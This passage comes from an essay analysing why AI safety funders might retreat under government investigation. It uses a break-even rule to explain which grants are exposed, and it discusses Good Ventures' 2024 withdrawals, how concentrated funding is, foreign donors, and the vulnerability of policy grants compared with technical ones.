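The government has investigated too few foundations for any funder to tell whether the odds are 3% or 8%, so a nervous board can justify almost any answer. The rule is more useful for explaining which grants are vulnerable than for making the decision.

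### Why small controversial grants go first

A small grant offers less extra value, but an investigation that it provokes costs just as much. With L still at $40 million:

| Grant | Good done per dollar, compared with the safe use | Extra value | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1.2 times | $2 million | 5% |
| $500,000 | 1.2 times | $100,000 | 0.25% |
| $500,000 | 5 times | $2 million | 5% |

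The $500,000 grant would have to do five times as much good per dollar as the safe alternative to be worth the same risk as the $10 million grant, and few programme officers could persuade a board that it would.

Small grants can also cause as much trouble as large ones. The Kennedy awards and the Cleveland grant each cost Ford less than $200,000, while its half-billion-dollar gift in 1955 caused no comparable trouble.

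The same arithmetic can lead a funder to abandon a whole category at once. Suppose it makes ten controversial grants, and having any of them adds 15 percentage points to the chance of an investigation, at an expected cost of $6 million. Dropping one grant saves nothing, because the other nine would attract the same attention. The funder should keep all ten if each is worth an extra $1 million, but drop them all if each is worth an extra $500,000. Outsiders would see the funder keep making these grants for years, then suddenly stop making any.

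A funder with a lot of unrelated work has more to lose from an investigation. About half of Coefficient Giving's 2026 money is a one-off surge for global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. An investigation prompted by an AI fellowship could take up the time of people who also approve grants for malaria nets. A funder that supports only AI safety has no unrelated programmes to protect, though it may have fewer lawyers to handle an investigation.

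The rule may also explain why some targets refuse to yield. It considers only the risk that a grant adds, and one more grant may add very little for a funder already under attack, as Open Society was.

### What the rule omits

A trustee may think it wrong to let officials choose a foundation's grantees, whatever the expected consequences. This kind of conviction is hard to quantify, and it probably explains some of the grants in the table's "defended" column better than any calculation does.

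The rule also leaves out the effect on other funders. Suppose six foundations support the same kind of work and one gives in. If that encourages officials and raises each of the other five's chance of being investigated by one percentage point, their combined expected cost rises by $2 million at the same L. That would cancel the whole benefit of V in the example above, but the first foundation would not bear the cost. Joint statements like those of 2025 are partly an attempt to deal with this problem.

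Being seen to yield also hurts the funder's standing with grantees and opponents. If the funder values that harm at $1 million, dropping the grant in the first example becomes less attractive, and the break-even p rises from 5% to 7.5%. A funder can avoid some of the harm by retreating quietly, which is one reason to expect quiet retreats.

Finally, the rule assumes that one person makes a foundation's decisions. The programme officer sees the grant's value most clearly, while a trustee may worry about being questioned under oath. Zhang (2026) reports in *House Panel Warns Singham-Linked Nonprofits Of Possible Depositions Over Subpoenas* that the House committee threatened the Singham groups with depositions of staff as well as officials. People who might have to testify will give L more weight than people who won't.

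### Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024

A funder can retreat without any official threatening it. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, announced it was leaving several causes that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. It said it had stretched itself too thin and that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. Coefficient's staff did not make the decision.

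People in the field said the dropped causes included the welfare of wild animals and invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems could have moral status. In the forum discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that the cuts fell where there was "low conviction + highest pain potential". This roughly matches a low V and a high p × L, except that the pain was mostly attention and stress. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations.

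Moskovitz gave an example of a grant that caused trouble years later. Many people in San Francisco blamed the couple for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed him. Moskovitz said the grant was for unrelated work and that he had not voted for Boudin. He had once suggested endowing an independent grantmaker that could fund stranger ideas, but his team told him critics would still blame him for its choices.

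Moskovitz did mention "anxiety about potential retribution" for the couple's national political work that year, but as an example of something he was willing to bear. He also agreed with a critic that his decisions had had a chilling effect on people who depended on the money, and said he had not intended this.

In October 2025 Good Ventures partly reversed course. It became open again to funding research on the moral status of AI and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Funding more groups on the right might make Good Ventures look less partisan under a Republican president, though the announcement did not give that as a reason.

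### What could push AI safety funders to retreat

The field depends heavily on the same couple. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the 2025 money listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* of 1 November 2026, and should supply about 54% of the 2026 money. These shares come from adding up the bulletin's estimates, which are rough and change between editions. This edition puts Longview's expected 2026 giving at $200 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's at $64 million, while the other edition puts them at $350 million and $30 million. Coefficient's expected $1 billion also covers other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, so its true share of AI safety funding is probably lower.

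However, some of the apparent alternatives also rely on Moskovitz. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. He is also among the first funders of Lightcone Commons, a new grant process whose first round was expected to give about $45 million. A group that lost Coefficient's support for political reasons might therefore find that the next funder it applies to also depends on his money.

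Business interests give officials another way to pressure donors. Henry Ford II worried about car sales, and a donor whose wealth is in an AI company may worry about government contracts or a share listing. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest case, since most of its influence and wealth come from its stake in a company that needs good relations with the government. Anthropic's staff may be harder to frighten because their employer is already in a public fight with the administration, but they have more reason to want that fight to end.

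Coefficient has tried to separate its grants from its investments. In October 2026 it said that it and Good Ventures would by default give the Against Malaria Foundation any shares from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies. This should weaken future accusations that its policy grants serve its own holdings. It is less clear what the policy means for the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved into a nonprofit.

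Policy grants raise p because they try to influence the people who can order investigations. Activists have also made the grants easy to find. In September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning about AI. DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned* then described a large project to trace the movement's network. A congressional aide would no longer need months to compile a list of grantees.

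The new donors are the hardest to predict. Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient had "basically no idea" how much money would come from Anthropic's donors, because they are just a group of individuals. Most have presumably never dealt with a subpoena, and someone who has been giving for six months has few public commitments to keep. If such a donor gives to a hospital instead, outsiders may never learn that the donor had planned to fund AI safety.

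### What could keep them in the field

The largest donors are alive and chose the cause themselves. Ford's trustees in 1969 were managing an old fortune for a permanent institution, so they had good reason to protect it. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) explains that Moskovitz and Tuna want to spend down their fortune. People who plan to give everything away have less use for an institution that will be safe in fifty years. But living donors can also change their minds quickly, as these two did in 2024, and no board of independent trustees can overrule them.

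Some of the money is held outside foundations, where the threat of losing tax exemption matters less. But holding it there offers little protection from a subpoena, as the inquiry into Singham's private companies and donor-advised funds shows.

Foreign funders will probably provide about 11% of the listed 2026 funding. Macroscopic, in Switzerland, expects to give up to $100 million, and the Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, plans to raise about the same. Jan Beckers, a German investor, has committed €50 million over three to seven years through a Berlin foundation. These funders could keep British and European research going if American donors withdrew.

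Foreign funders would be less help to American groups. CIFF's experience suggests that being foreign makes a funder a more attractive target, and the Singham inquiry reached his American grantees while he lived in Shanghai. Astralis also works on cooperation with China, which is sensible if both countries are building dangerous systems, but a hostile committee could easily present it as foreign influence.

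Public worry about AI gives these funders an advantage that Kinsey's supporters lacked. A post on the newsletter thezvi cites polling in which 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters, so few politicians would lose an election for attacking AI safety funders.

Congress has also treated some grantees as experts. The president of METR and the head of Apollo Research, another group that tests AI systems, testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn. An observer sympathetic to AI safety called the hearing extremely bipartisan and noted that Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, played a prominent role. Senators who have relied on a group's testimony have some reason to defend it, but the IRS could still audit the group.

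The Democrats' midterm victory should reduce the danger from congressional committees. In its *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026), Morrison Foerster expected a Democratic Congress to concentrate on companies' dealings with the Trump administration. But AI safety donors have critics on the left too. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. The president also still controls the agencies most able to hurt a funder.

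Expected gifts from AI company staff could make the field less dependent on one couple. If thousands of employees give separately, officials can't stop the money by frightening two people. But the gifts depend on share prices, and TNW points out that a fall in AI stocks would cut funding for scrutinising AI companies just when scrutiny might matter more. A political attack on the companies could have the same effect, even if it didn't target philanthropy.

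### If the largest funder left

If a funder that provides 60% of a field's money leaves, and other funders replace a quarter of what it gave, the field loses 45% of its original budget. In a $1 billion field, the departing funder withdraws $600 million, the others add $150 million, and $550 million remains.

Replacing even that much would be hard, because the remaining funders were giving $400 million and would have to give 37.5% more. If ten funders had given equal amounts and one left, the other nine could replace a quarter of its share by giving less than 3% more, and the field would lose only 7.5% of its funding.

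Under the same assumption, Coefficient's estimated shares imply a loss of 54% at its 2025 level and about 40% at its expected 2026 level. The quarter is an invented figure and may be too generous. If Coefficient left for political reasons, other funders would face similar risks and might be reluctant to take its place. Moskovitz would presumably also stop giving through other channels.

A complete exit is unlikely. Coefficient has worked on AI safety for over a decade, and Berger thinks events have proved its early bets right. In September 2026, shortly before the attacks on effective altruism intensified, Coefficient invited people to found new AI safety organisations and offered each organisation from $200,000 to more than $200 million.

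A partial retreat is more plausible and could do serious damage while barely changing total funding. Suppose policy work makes up $200 million of the $1 billion, and the main funder pays for 60% of that as well. If it withdraws only from policy work and other funders replace a quarter of the lost money, total funding falls by 9%, but policy funding falls by 45%. Technical grants could grow enough in the same year to keep the total from falling at all.

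### Which grants are most exposed

Politicians have reacted most strongly to money that reached their own elections and offices. In 1969 members of Congress were angriest about voter registration, awards to a senator's former staff, and a rival candidate who gave his foundation's money to churches. AI policy fellowships carry a similar risk because they place people in government offices. Each fellowship costs little enough that a funder could easily give it up.

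Fellowships have already attracted attention. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner published an investigation of a nonprofit that had placed fellows in "key government offices" and, eight days later, one of a fellowship for journalists. The first investigation is more damaging, since a fellow who advises a senator on AI may influence a law that affects the donor's cause. A funder could reduce the danger by paying fellows through a group with several unrelated donors and publishing every placement, but publishing the placements would also give critics a more complete list.

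Advocacy for restricting AI is about as exposed. Tallinn's published priorities include speed limits on AI, liability laws and off-switches, which are close to what the administration opposes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published recommendations for 115 grants on 30 September 2026, during the campaign against effective altruism. They totalled more than twice the fund's highest estimate. This is some evidence against a retreat, but applications had closed in April, and the funders may have made most of their choices before the attacks began.

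The fund has also become more careful about whom it supports. Its organisers said they did not want to recommend work that would "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. In October, days after announcing its grants, the fund withdrew a recommendation because of a researcher's public statements, which it said conflicted with its values. There is no sign that officials had any part in the decision. But checking what grantees say in public could easily become a way of avoiding political trouble, as screening did in the 1950s.

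Small and unusual grants were losing some support even without government scrutiny. The Long-Term Future Fund, which used to make 100 to 200 small grants a year, closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed friction within their institution over grants to individuals, companies and groups close to policy. A new fund has replaced it, but a funder that already finds such grants awkward needs little outside pressure to stop making them.

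Groups that test AI models are somewhere in the middle. METR's work is technical, but a bad result can embarrass a company or support a new law, and critics have already called for an investigation of its funding. Few other organisations can do the work, so V is high and the case for keeping these grants is strong.

Technical research is the least exposed to government scrutiny. A study of how to detect deception in an AI model names no politician and supports no particular bill. The American government also funds similar work. DARPA, its defence research agency, and the National Science Foundation jointly run AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for a year's research on understanding and controlling AI. Officials would therefore have trouble calling a foundation's grant for such research subversive. A funder under pressure might move money from policy to technical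 work, and could honestly report that its spending on AI safety had gone up.
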